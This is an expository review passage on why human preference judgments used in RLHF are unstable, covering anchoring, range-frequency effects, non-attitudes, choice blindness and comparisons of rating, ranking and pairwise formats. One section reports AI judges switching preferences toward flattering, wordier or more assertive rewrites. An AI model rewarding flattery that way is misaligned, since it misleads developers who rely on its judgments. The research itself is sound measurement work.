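Every method of combining preferences assumes that people had them before anyone asked. A rater who has never thought about how long an answer about sleep should be may form a view only when she sees two answers, and small details of the question can then influence that view. Psychologists and survey researchers have studied these effects for decades, mostly on estimates, prices and political opinions.

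### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency of people's judgments to stay close to a number they have just considered. In the best-known demonstration, from Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), researchers spun a wheel of fortune to get a number between 0 and 100. People first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who got 10 and 45 among those who got 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

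People can also anchor on their own unfinished calculations. High school students had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and their median answer was 2,250. Another group saw the same numbers in ascending order, and its median was 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman attribute both results to people starting from an initial value and adjusting it too little.

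### Orderly prices at an arbitrary level

These estimates have right answers that people might not know. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed that anchors also affect what people think something is worth to them. They asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product. Either answer could lead to a real purchase.

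The table gives the average prices for two of the products among the fifth of students with the lowest numbers and the fifth with the highest.

| Social security digits | Trackball | Keyboard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $8.64 | $16.09 | $7.45 |
| Highest fifth | $26.18 | $55.64 | $29.46 |

The price of the keyboard more than tripled, yet over 95% of students valued it above the trackball. Ariely and colleagues call this coherent arbitrariness, because relative prices are orderly but their overall level is arbitrary.

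They suggest that people have only a range of acceptable prices in mind. Someone might think an average wine is worth between $5 and $30, but that range doesn't tell her whether to buy it at $25. If she happens to buy it, then to stay consistent with that choice she must value a rare wine at more than $25, and her later prices will look as if they came from a settled preference.

In a second experiment, 132 people at MIT listened to an unpleasant 30-second tone. Some then considered whether they would hear it again if paid 10 cents, and others if paid 50 cents. When they later named the lowest payment they would accept for similar tones, the first group asked for 40 cents on average and the second for 60. They had all just heard the tone, so a lack of information can't explain the difference.

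Both groups valued the keyboard more than the trackball, which is reassuring for a reward model. But the difference was $7 in one group and $29 in the other, only because of an irrelevant number. A developer who wanted to know how strongly people preferred the keyboard would get a very different answer from each group.

Ariely and colleagues also point out that someone who remembers her earlier choices and sticks to them will never violate transitivity. A rater can therefore be consistent enough to pass a test for cycles without having had a preference before her first choice.

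### Why a rating depends on the other items

Even without an explicit anchor, the other items that people see can change a rating. In the 1960s the American psychologist Allen Parducci proposed range-frequency theory, in which a rating is a compromise between two positions:

rating = w × position in the range + (1 − w) × position in the ranking

An item's position in the range is how far it lies from the worst item toward the best. Its position in the ranking is the share of the other items that are worse. The weight w is often close to a half.

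Suppose a rater scores five responses from 0 to 100 by averaging how far up the set's quality range each response is, as a percentage, with the percentage of the other responses it beats. If the true qualities are 0, 6, 7, 8 and 10, the response with a quality of 6 is 60% of the way up the range and beats 25% of the others, so it gets 42.5. In a set with qualities 0, 1, 2, 6 and 10, it is still 60% of the way up but beats 75% of the others, so it gets 67.5. The best response gets 100 in both sets, so the gap between these two responses falls from 57.5 points to 32.5, although neither response has changed.

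Within one set, the formula never reverses the order of two responses. This is a good reason to compare responses side by side rather than rely on ratings given on different days. It is less helpful for graded comparisons. If raters judge differences in the same way, a rater may call a moderately better response "slightly better" after just seeing several enormous differences, but "much better" after seeing only tiny ones.

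### Answers without opinions

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that on several political issues, people's answers to a question only weakly predicted their answers to the same question later. He concluded that many of them had no opinion and were answering more or less at random. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

Jon Krosnick applied the idea of satisficing to surveys. People who satisfice accept the first answer that seems good enough instead of considering every option carefully. They may well have an opinion but not make the effort to work it out. A developer could reduce satisficing with shorter tasks or better pay, but neither would give raters an opinion about something they don't care about.

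The wording and order of questions also affect people's answers. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of asking whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television or whether it should "allow" them. The two questions have the same practical meaning, but people answer them differently. Such changes affect answers to questions about opinions more than answers to questions about facts.

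### Order and layout in data labeling

Frauke Kreuter, Stephanie Eckman and their colleagues have tested these effects on people who label training data. Kern and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which raters judged whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. The raters labeled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first, and 39.3% when it came second.

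The 2023 experiment randomly assigned 917 raters to five layouts. Three raters judged each of 3,000 tweets under each layout.

| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
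| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

Raters gave the fewest positive answers to each question when both appeared on one screen. This is consistent with satisficing, since that layout needs the fewest clicks and one tick was enough to move on. In three of the four comparisons of order, raters gave positive answers to a question more often when it came first.

Because the assignment was random, this is strong evidence that layout changes labels. The effect of layout on trained models is less clear. The researchers trained a separate classifier on the labels from each layout, and the accuracy of the hate speech classifiers, averaged over positive and negative cases, ranged only from 68.1% to 70.4%. The classifiers disagreed about individual tweets, but each was trained on labels from different people, so there would have been some disagreement anyway. They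 also did no better when tested on labels from their own layout than on labels from another.

### Scoring nearly the same thing twice

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of the judgments used in RLHF are not preferences. They looked for cases where one rater had scored two very similar items, and called the scores inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. Their data are all numerical ratings, which don't directly show how stable pairwise comparisons are.

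In PRISM, a dataset of scores for chatbot responses, 136 of 683 similar pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent. In *PluriHarms* (2026), where 100 Americans scored how harmful 150 prompts were, 240 of 673 similar pairs (35.7%) were inconsistent. This dataset contains no chatbot responses, so its scores are judgments of what users ask for.

The 35.7% is hard to interpret because it comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and four of those pairs differ in substance. In one, the first prompt asks how a school records grades and the second asks what personal details it keeps about its students. A rater could reasonably find the second prompt 20 points more harmful. Most of the 240 inconsistent cases come from these four pairs. In the other three pairs, whose prompts Ghafouri and colleagues consider equivalent, 29% of the scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

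The PRISM figure depends heavily on which pairs are counted. In a robustness check on a much larger pool of pairs, the rate was 54.9%. That pool may include different responses to the same message, which raters have good reason to score differently.

The clearest cases are 44 pairs in which a PRISM rater scored exactly the same response to the same prompt, from the same model, at least 15 points apart. One rater gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases into four types:

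| Type | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | The greeting |
| Preference constructed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement error | 4 | A response that only repeated the user's question, scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

The researchers classified 57% of these cases as non-attitudes, but they had selected the cases for being inconsistent, so the figure doesn't apply to RLHF judgments in general. They also report that every inconsistency about greetings and other generic content was a non-attitude, but generic content was one of their reasons for classifying a case that way. Range-frequency theory offers another possible explanation for the greeting's inconsistent scores. PRISM raters scored opening responses alongside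 other chatbots' responses to the same message, and the theory would predict a high score next to poor greetings and a low score next to better ones.

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistency changes the overall result. For each rater and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, they divided the variance of the rater's scores within the theme by the variance of random samples of their scores. A ratio near 1 means a rater's scores varied as much within a theme as across all prompts. The half of raters with lower ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher, on average, than the half with higher ratios.

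They report that filtering out the less consistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. In this simulation, five randomly drawn raters judged each prompt, and a rater's average score above 50 counted as a vote for "harmful". But in the paper's appendix, keeping only the more consistent raters flipped 17 labels, and keeping only the less consistent ones flipped 11. If all 150 prompts were included, 17 flips is 11.3%, and the 18.6% seems to come from adding the 17 and 11 flips together.

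A bigger problem is that the ratio doesn't measure whether a rater answers the same question the same way each time. A rater who distinguishes mild privacy requests from serious ones will give varied scores on that theme and may count as inconsistent, while a rater who gives every privacy request a 90 will count as consistent. PluriHarms makes this more likely because its prompts deliberately cover different degrees of harm. Majority labels are also easy to flip when many prompts are near the middle of the scale. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026), which reuses the data, notes that the dataset's creators favored prompts of intermediate harm. The flips show that the choice of raters matters, but they are weak evidence that the removed raters had no real preferences.

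That later paper also reports that PluriHarms raters chose "Unsure" instead of giving a score in only 275 of 15,000 judgments. If non-attitudes are common in these data, offering an "Unsure" option does little to reveal them.

### Repeating a comparison after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest that provides more direct evidence about comparisons of AI responses. In the study, 87 people compared pairs of responses to queries from their own ChatGPT histories. One response in each pair used personal information about the participant, and the other did not. Three days later, ten of the participants repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices.

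They preferred the same response again in 68.0% of the comparisons. Judgments of "much better" held in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%), and judgments of "slightly better" held in 17 of 29 (58.6%). The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few people it could easily be chance. The researchers nevertheless used only "much better" judgments to test their reward model.

The overall figure is low, given that people were judging answers to their own questions and the researchers had chosen pairs that differed substantially. Different InstructGPT raters agreed with each other slightly more often, at 72.6%, but the comparison is loose because the tasks differed and a switch to "about the same" counted as a change in the retest. Still, if people often change their own answers, different values can't explain all the disagreement between people.

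Ignoring switches to a tie, at least two explanations fit the 68% equally well. Under Converse's, 36% of the judgments reflect fixed preferences and the other 64% are coin flips, half of which match by luck. Under Bradley-Terry, every comparison has a response that the rater would choose 80% of the time. Only the first explanation would justify discarding many judgments. Asking a third time wouldn't separate them, because both predict three matching answers 52% of the time. For four matching answers, they predict 44% and 41%, so a developer would need thousands of repeated comparisons to tell them apart.

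### Choice blindness

People are also poor at noticing when someone misreports their choice, an effect called choice blindness. In an experiment on faces, researchers secretly swapped the photograph a person had chosen for the one they had rejected, and people failed to notice at the time in 87% of cases.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the experiment with AI responses. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and explained some of their choices. On four of the pairs, the page that asked for an explanation presented the rejected response as the one they had selected. They did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 people missed all four. One person chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the substituted response as "specific and accurate", although it called Lucifer a planet.

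The 91% figure probably overstates how many people were fooled. Only an explicit objection counted as noticing, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Nine of them never objected during the task but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Some explanations also referred to the participant's original choice.

More importantly, the computer recorded each choice before the swap. The experiment shows that people soon forget which response they chose, or don't check, and that they can invent reasons for a choice they never made. It doesn't show that the original choice was arbitrary, because a rater could have a sound reason for preferring one answer about Lucifer and still fail to recognize the text a moment later. Ordinary labeling has no swap, so the stored preference would be unaffected.

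Choice blindness matters more to developers who train on written reasons, because raters may make up those reasons after choosing. It could also affect later judgments. Wu notes that in earlier studies, swapping people's choices between faces influenced which faces they chose next. Asking people to compare the same two responses again after a swap would show whether this happens with AI responses too.

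Wu also found that participants agreed with the preferences recorded in Anthropic's data only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. This casts more doubt on the labels themselves than the previous result does.

### Do the errors average out?

People often treat unstable judgments as noise that enough data will cancel out, and this is mostly right for the ranking of responses. If a fifth of all judgments are coin flips, a response that would otherwise win 90% of comparisons against another wins 82%, and it still gets the higher score.

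But more data doesn't restore the size of the gap. In this example, the coin flips reduce the Bradley-Terry gap from 2.20 to 1.52. A response that would otherwise win 99% of comparisons wins 89%, and its gap falls from 4.60 to 2.11, so large gaps shrink more than small ones. A developer who knew how common the coin flips were could correct for this, as Christiano and colleagues tried to do.

In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) divide labeling errors into three kinds. The first comes from the item, as when an ambiguous sentence misleads everyone. The second comes from a rater's stable tendencies, such as a habit of choosing longer answers. The third comes from the situation, as when a tired rater has a lapse. Repeated judgments from one rater average out situational errors. Judgments from many raters can average out personal tendencies that differ in direction,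 but neither method removes an error that everyone makes.

Two of the supposedly equivalent pairs in PluriHarms illustrate the difference. One pair is about how to find security weaknesses in an app, and the other is about how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. Ghafouri and colleagues found that in each pair, between 22% and 24% of raters gave the two prompts scores more than 30 points apart. But the average scores for the app prompts were nearly identical, at 48.2 and 49.3, so individual inconsistencies canceled out. The averages for the reactor prompts were 79.6 and 64.7. Asking more people would only measure that 15-point difference more precisely. The difference could be an effect of wording, although one of the prompts mentions increasing the reactor's power output, which some people may have found less sinister.

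Circumstances that many raters share can have the same effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could shift what raters reward, though they have no data showing that this happens. If rested raters chose the long sleep answer 70% of the time and exhausted ones chose it 40% of the time, its share of choices in a dataset with equal numbers of both would approach 55% as the dataset grew.

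High agreement between raters doesn't rule out shared errors either. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, point out that raters can agree because they all misread the instructions the same way.

Which labels are wrong can matter more than how many are wrong. Wu trained reward models on Anthropic's data after reversing some of the labels. Reversing a random 30% changed which response a small reward model ranked higher in 20% of test pairs, while reversing the 30% with the smallest score gaps changed the ranking in 40%. This test is probably harsher than real rating errors, because it reversed every one of those close judgments, whereas more than half of the "slightly better" judgments held in the three-day retest.

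The experiments with anchors and layouts settle part of the dispute, because random errors would not have moved whole groups in one direction. It is still unclear how much of the inconsistency in pairwise data is systematic in this way. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown whether filtering or reweighting judgments by consistency produces better reward models. They suggest that developers repeat 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between, which would add roughly the same percentage to the cost. These repeats would measure random errors but miss any bias that was the same both times. To detect that bias, developers would also have to vary the wording, layout or order at random.

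### Anchoring in pairwise comparisons

None of these studies directly tests anchoring on pairwise comparisons of AI responses. Ghafouri and colleagues propose showing the same two responses in both orders to check for anchoring and satisficing, but did not run this check.

Comparisons may resist anchors, because an anchor that raises a rater's opinion of both responses equally doesn't change which one she prefers. A generous mood cancels out in Thurstone's law in the same way. Anchors moved the business students' prices a great deal, but nearly all the students still valued the keyboard more.

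However, the keyboard and trackball were easy to rank. An anchor could have more influence when two responses are close, or when a rater has to say how much better one is. An anchor could also favor one response directly. Developers increasingly have an AI model suggest a label for a person to review, and Kern and colleagues warn that people may rely too much on the suggestion.

A developer could test whether an AI judge's verdict anchors raters by randomly showing them a verdict for A, a verdict for B, or no verdict before they compare the same two responses. To test whether earlier pairs anchor ratings of strength, the developer could start some raters on pairs with huge differences and others on pairs with tiny ones, then give everyone the same pair with a moderate difference. If both groups chose the same winner equally often but differed on whether it was "slightly better" or "much better",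 the earlier pairs would have changed only the strength ratings.

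## Ratings, rankings and comparisons tested against each other

An anchor can change the prices people name without changing which product they prefer, so the way people are asked for a judgment (the elicitation format) affects what their answers can reveal. Researchers have compared formats using parents' values, lists of words, paintings and AI responses, but have judged success by different standards.

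### What makes one format better than another

A format that recovers what raters value might make different raters agree more often, or make the same rater more consistent from one week to the next. It might also predict a rater's other choices, such as which chatbot she keeps using, and the trade-offs she would make, such as whether she would give up a spelling fix to get a dose corrected. Cost matters too, because a cheaper format lets a developer collect more judgments.

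These standards can conflict. Suppose one answer confidently states the wrong dose of a medicine, and another gives the right dose with several caveats. When raters see both, 90% choose the confident one. When they score each answer separately, their scores are noisier, but 60% give the correct answer the higher score. Two randomly chosen raters agree 82% of the time when comparing and 52% of the time when rating. The comparisons produce more agreement, but most of them favor the answer with the wrong dose. Low agreement counts against a format, because answers that vary at random can't predict anything, but high agreement doesn't show that the format works.

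Predicting other choices is a harder test of a format, though the result depends on which choices. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that when YouTube showed people fewer tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above that of a comparison group after three months. A format that perfectly predicted the next click would have favored the tabloid videos.

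### How the four formats work

| Format | What the rater does | What the answers provide | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Scores each response, for example from 1 to 7 | A position between a fixed top and bottom | Raters use the scale differently and give many responses the same score |
| Ranking | Puts several responses in order | An order, without showing whether the best one is good | Raters tire and order long lists carelessly |
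| Best-worst scaling | Picks the best and worst of a small set, usually four | Part of an order, and a score after many sets | Scores depend on the other responses in the sets |
| Pairwise choice | Picks the better of two responses | The order of one pair, and a latent scale after many pairs | Trivial differences can decide close pairs |

Ratings also depend on which other responses a rater has seen, as range-frequency theory predicts.

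Best-worst scaling, which Jordan Louviere developed around 1990, is the least familiar of these formats. *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) explains that picking the best and worst of four items settles five of the six pairs. If a rater picks A as best and D as worst, then A beats B, C and D, and B and C both beat D, which leaves only B against C undecided. An item's score is the share of its appearances in which raters pick it as best, minus the share in which they pick it as worst. An item that raters always pick as best scores 1 however far ahead it is, so the score, like choice frequency, can't distinguish a large lead from an even larger one.

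The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of items. A list of 3,207 words has about 5.1 million pairs, while best-worst scaling needs roughly 4,800 to 6,400 sets of four. People don't have to compare every pair, because a Bradley-Terry model can estimate the missing comparisons, but comparing can still be slow. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), people who compared videos of an assistive robot made only about 41 comparisons in 30 minutes and became severely fatigued.

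### Ratings against rankings in surveys

In 1980 the General Social Survey, a large American survey, asked people about 13 qualities in a child, including honesty, obedience and curiosity. Some picked the three most desirable and three least desirable qualities, then the single best and worst. Others rated the importance of every quality on a five-point scale. Alwin and Krosnick (1985), in *The measurement of values in surveys*, found that both methods put the qualities in a similar order on average but gave different results about how individuals differ.

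*The Measurement of Values for Children*, a longer report on the experiment, gives figures for 655 parents who ranked the qualities and 318 who rated them. The two groups put the qualities in nearly the same average order, with a correlation of 0.966. Parents who ranked fell roughly along one line, from those who valued self-direction, such as curiosity and good judgment, to those who valued conformity, such as obedience and manners. Among parents who rated, the two sets of values had a positive correlation of 0.68. The report attributes this to some people giving everything a high rating.

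Rankings remove this habit, but they also remove real differences in how much people care. If the top quality gets 5 points and the bottom one gets 1, every parent's points add up to 39, whether she cares deeply about all 13 qualities or barely cares about any. Ranking one quality higher means ranking another lower, so the format creates some of the opposition between self-direction and conformity.

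Parents' education, occupation, income, race and religion explained 44% of the variation in their values when measured by rankings and 27% when measured by ratings. The report treats this as evidence that rankings are more valid, but the test favored rankings. The researchers chose these characteristics because they had predicted parents' values in earlier studies, which used rankings. The report also cites an estimate that rankings take about three times as long as ratings.

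Krosnick and Alwin (1988), in *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis*, removed people who had rated all the qualities about equally. The remaining ratings gave results much like those from rankings. This suggested that the people removed had avoided difficult choices, but some may really have valued the qualities equally.

Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996) found evidence for this second view in *Rankings, ratings, and the measurement of values*. They had the same people rank and rate 42 values, give their attitudes on 30 controversial issues and judge whether 74 behaviors were ethical. The researchers expected 36 links between the values and these other answers, and across those links ratings predicted better than rankings overall. Ratings also tended to do better among people who gave many values the same rating, the group that Krosnick and Alwin had thought least trustworthy.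 Making these people rank values they held equally may have added noise, as forcing a choice between tied responses can. This test is also closer to what a developer needs, because it measures how well ratings and rankings predict a person's other judgments instead of linking values to education or income.

The 0.966 correlation is a reason to use the cheaper format if a developer wants only the average order of some responses. But a developer who wants to know how raters differ, perhaps to personalize a chatbot, could reach opposite conclusions from ratings and rankings.

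### Best-worst scaling against ratings

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, had crowdworkers judge how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were. For ratings, 20 people scored each term from −4 to 4. For best-worst scaling, 10 people judged each of 6,414 sets of four terms. Both methods used the same total number of answers.

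The researchers repeatedly split each set of answers into random halves and compared the rankings from the two halves. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with 30% as many answers. The biggest difference was on positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", where the correlation was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings. When people rated 180 of the terms a second time, between a few minutes and a few days later, 37% of the ratings changed, by an average of 1.27 points. The researchers ran this check only on ratings.

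The 30% figure understates how much work best-worst scaling would take for AI responses. Each best-worst answer covers four terms, so raters had to consider each term 12 times to reach a correlation of 0.95, compared with 10 times for ratings. The extra reading hardly matters for single words, but reading is most of the work in judging a long response. If raters had to read four responses for every best-worst answer, the method would no longer save work.

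Kiritchenko and Mohammad treat reproducible scores as a sign of accurate ones, since nobody knows the true sentiment of a word. This is reasonable for sentiment, where the researchers want to measure something close to people's shared understanding of a word, but it is riskier for medical answers, because raters can agree on a wrong answer.

### Rating and comparing the same AI responses

In the HelpSteer2 project, raters scored two responses for helpfulness on a five-point scale and then compared them. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in scores and the strength of preference. When two responses had the same score, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so the comparisons captured differences too small to show on a five-point scale. But raters made both judgments in the same task, and may have chosen preferences that matched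 the scores they had just given.

The project also shows how easily filtering can produce agreement. Raters' agreement on comparisons rose from 0.489 to 0.878 (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) after the researchers removed outlying judgments and pairs without a clear winner, but the remaining judgments were no more accurate than before.

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings and comparisons separately and found that the two gave different results for 58% of 500 pairs. This includes every pair where one format produced a tie and the other a winner. Raters gave many responses the top score of 7, which would produce ties, so complete reversals were probably much rarer. Some of the disagreement is noise, since a single rater's comparisons matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit when just one side called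 a tie. In one example, though, raters gave the denser response a higher score but chose the more accurate one when they compared the two. Seeing both may have exposed an error that was easy to miss when reading one response alone.

Bansal and colleagues also trained reward models on ratings and comparisons from GPT-3.5-Turbo, then used each to choose the best of several answers. When people evaluated the chosen answers by comparison, training on comparisons improved on the original language model by 11.2 points, and training on ratings by 5.3. When people evaluated them by rating, the gains were 4 points for comparisons and 5 for ratings. The last difference is tiny, but the pattern suggests that when developers use the same format for training and testing, the test may favor whatever that format emphasizes.

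### Fifteen experts and 150 paintings

The most thorough comparison of the two formats is *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), in which 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings. The paintings were divided into three categories of 50, each judged by five experts. The experts rated each painting from 1 to 5 on brush technique, color, composition, artistic conception and overall quality, which gave 3,750 ratings. Two days later they compared half of all possible pairs within each category on the same qualities, with ties allowed, which gave 45,900 comparisons.

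To measure agreement, the researchers turned each expert's answers into a ranking of the 50 paintings.

| Measure | Comparisons | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the five experts' rankings (1 is perfect) | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| Correlation between rankings from two parts of the panel | 0.836 | 0.757 |
| Accuracy in separating high-, medium- and low-quality paintings | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Share of pairs an expert ordered the same way as the group | 0.787 | 0.694 |

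Experts used the rating scale very differently, although they could look at reference paintings for each score while rating. Scores of 1 or 5 made up 10% of one expert's ratings and 81% of another's. Experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. Comparisons avoid this problem because an expert who dislikes extreme scores can still say which painting is better. When experts judged the same pair again, they gave the same answer 78% to 93% of the time, depending on the expert. Each expert's choices were also largely transitive, with violations in at most 4.5% of groups of three paintings.

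All of the experts rated the paintings before comparing them, so they already knew them well, which may have helped the comparisons. The comparisons may also contain a shared bias. Every expert chose the painting labeled A more than half the time (52.8% to 70.0%). The better painting may have been A more often. But if experts tended to favor A, and some paintings were A more often than others, this would have raised agreement without improving the rankings.

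The comparisons also took far more expert time than the ratings, about 108 hours compared with 7, or about 7.2 hours per expert compared with 28 minutes. One expert's comparisons had an average correlation of 0.860 with the ranking from the full panel's comparisons. Three experts' ratings, which took about 1.4 hours in total, had a correlation of 0.910 with the full panel's ratings. The ratings have an advantage here, because three experts make up more of a five-person panel than one does. Still, the study doesn't show that comparisons give a better ranking for the same amount of expert time.

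Zhao and colleagues then combined the formats. They used the comparisons to place paintings on a latent scale and chose three to six paintings in each group as anchors, because the experts' ratings of them were especially close. The anchors' ratings guided the latent scale and determined how to convert a painting's position q into a score from 1 to 5:

score = 1 + 4 × logistic(a × q + b)

The researchers chose a and b to make the anchors' scores match their ratings as closely as possible. When they built the latent scale in two ways, with Elo ratings and with Davidson's model of ties, the final scores differed by an average of 0.16 points, compared with 0.28 without anchors. The close match between the two methods shows that the choice of statistical method matters little, but both used the same judgments, so they would share any bias in those judgments.

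Anchors could also supply the fixed reference point that a Bradley-Terry model lacks. If raters scored a few responses to each prompt, the developer could tell a prompt with several good answers from one with only bad ones. This would work only if a 4 meant the same thing on every prompt. Zhao and colleagues make a similar assumption when they use the same a and b for all three categories, although a different panel judged each category.

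### Rating first and comparing the best

*The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) combines ratings and comparisons by treating a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item of middling quality. This explains why ratings have trouble separating the best responses. Suppose raters give a thumbs-up whenever a response beats the imaginary one, and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. A response five points above the imaginary one gets a thumbs-up 99.3% of the time, and a response seven points above gets one 99.9% of the time. Telling the two apart this way would take many hundreds of ratings, whereas in a direct comparison the better response would win 88% of the time.

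The researchers tested the idea in simulations with 100 items, a few of which were far better or worse than the rest. Each comparison used eight times as much of the budget as a rating. The simulated raters rated items first, and the program then chose mostly high-scoring items for them to compare. Accuracy was about 0.6 with either format alone and over 0.9 with a mixture, as measured by a correlation that gave the best items much more weight. It stayed near 0.9 as long as each format received at least a tenth of the budget.

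That gain came with a budget large enough for 1,000 ratings of every item, which no developer would buy. Mixing brought no gain in simpler simulations, where all items counted equally, both formats cost the same, and the program chose pairs at random. In those simulations, comparisons had a slight edge. The simulated raters also behaved as the model assumes, so they had none of the habits that Zhao and colleagues found in real experts.

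Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, also recommend starting with ratings, because early comparisons may be wasted on pairs of bad items. After each judgment, their algorithm estimates whether another rating or another comparison would be worth more for its cost. In simulations, it chose better items than existing methods. They warn that such an algorithm can overestimate the usefulness of ratings, because a rating provides information about the average quality of all the items, which reduces uncertainty about each one but doesn't help to choose among them.

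This approach suits a developer who wants to find the best few responses or models. It is also promising for reward models, because training pushes a language model toward high-scoring responses, where ranking mistakes do the most damage. HelpSteer2 offers modest support from human data, since its most accurate reward model was trained on ratings and then on graded comparisons.

### What happens with AI judges

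AI models now make many of these judgments. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found a reason to have these models rate responses rather than compare them, though their evidence doesn't cover human judges. They took responses that an AI judge had rejected and rewrote them to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judge then changed its preference in about 35% of cases when it compared responses, but in only 9% when it scored them separately. The results were similar for all four judges, which had between 3 and 72 billion parameters.

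In another test, the judges were supposed to assess only whether responses followed formatting instructions, and both responses in each pair followed all of them. When the judges scored each response separately, they gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of pairs, but when they compared the two directly, they declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons. They usually based their preference on something irrelevant to the instructions. The same danger arises in the example of the confident wrong dose, where raters agree on a feature that shouldn't count.

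Ratings may look better in these tests than they are. A judge that gave every response a 6 would never change its scores and would always rate equally good responses the same, but it would be useless for training. People might also react differently to a confident tone, and nobody has run the same test on human raters with both formats.

### Changing the rater to fit the model

The studies so far look for the question that best suits raters. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead try to make people's answers fit the model that will learn from them.

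Their participants watched short clips of a vehicle in a simple delivery game. The vehicle lost one point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching the goal. Suppose one three-move path picks up a coin but leads away from the goal, for a loss of two points, and another heads straight for the goal without a coin, for a loss of three. Someone who judges by partial return, which counts only the points so far, will prefer the first path. Someone who judges by regret, which measures how far each path departs from the best possible play, will prefer the second, because the detour loses more points than the coin adds. A developer who assumes the wrong rule will therefore misinterpret the person's choice.

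The researchers tried three ways to influence which rule people used. Showing people each path's partial return or regret moved their choices toward that quantity, and so did teaching them to calculate it. Both effects were clear, although each training group had only ten people. When people learned a rule in one game and then judged another, partial return carried over but regret did not, perhaps because regret was tiring to calculate.

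The easiest method was to change the question. Some people were asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and others "Which path reflects better decision-making?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" The question about outcomes moved choices slightly but reliably toward partial return, while the question about decisions had no clear effect. In a version of the game with random tunnels, a third wording, intended to make people consider where each path was likely to lead, instead moved choices significantly toward regret. With nine or ten people per group, these results show that wording can matter, but they don't show that a developer can predict its effect.

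Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that these methods change how people express their values, not the values themselves. This is convincing for the game, because the researchers told everyone what each coin and move was worth, so only the rule for turning those values into choices could change. Raters of chatbot responses have no such list of points. A developer who teaches them to prefer thorough answers may be clarifying the question or telling them what to value, and their choices would look the same either way.

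Training raters could make a reward model's assumptions true. Suppose raters learn to give each response up to five points for accuracy and up to three for tone, then choose the one with the higher total. They will agree with each other, their choices will contain few cycles, and a Bradley-Terry model will fit those choices well. But the model's scores will reflect the weights the developer chose. The developer may want this, as when a hospital sets the standard for medical answers, but the scores won't show what the raters would have preferred without the training.

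Raters may also change their answers without any training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people overrode their own judgments when they believed their answers would teach an AI system. A rater who enjoys blunt jokes may choose the polite answer because she thinks a chatbot should be polite.

One remedy is to ask raters both which response they enjoyed more and which one a chatbot should give, and to store the answers separately. In a similar example from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, people who judge outcomes will say that winning a lottery is better than losing, while people who judge decisions will say that buying the ticket was a mistake. To check whether training had changed raters' values, a developer could train a random half of them and then ask everyone to make trade-offs that the training never mentioned, such as whether to correct a spelling mistake or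 a wrong dose. If the two halves chose differently, the training probably changed more than how raters answered the original question.

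## Prices, budgets and magnitude scales

A developer can't tell from scores, rankings or comparisons of responses how many spelling fixes a dose correction is worth. In other formats, raters give an amount, such as a number on an open-ended scale, points from a budget, a chance in a lottery or a price.

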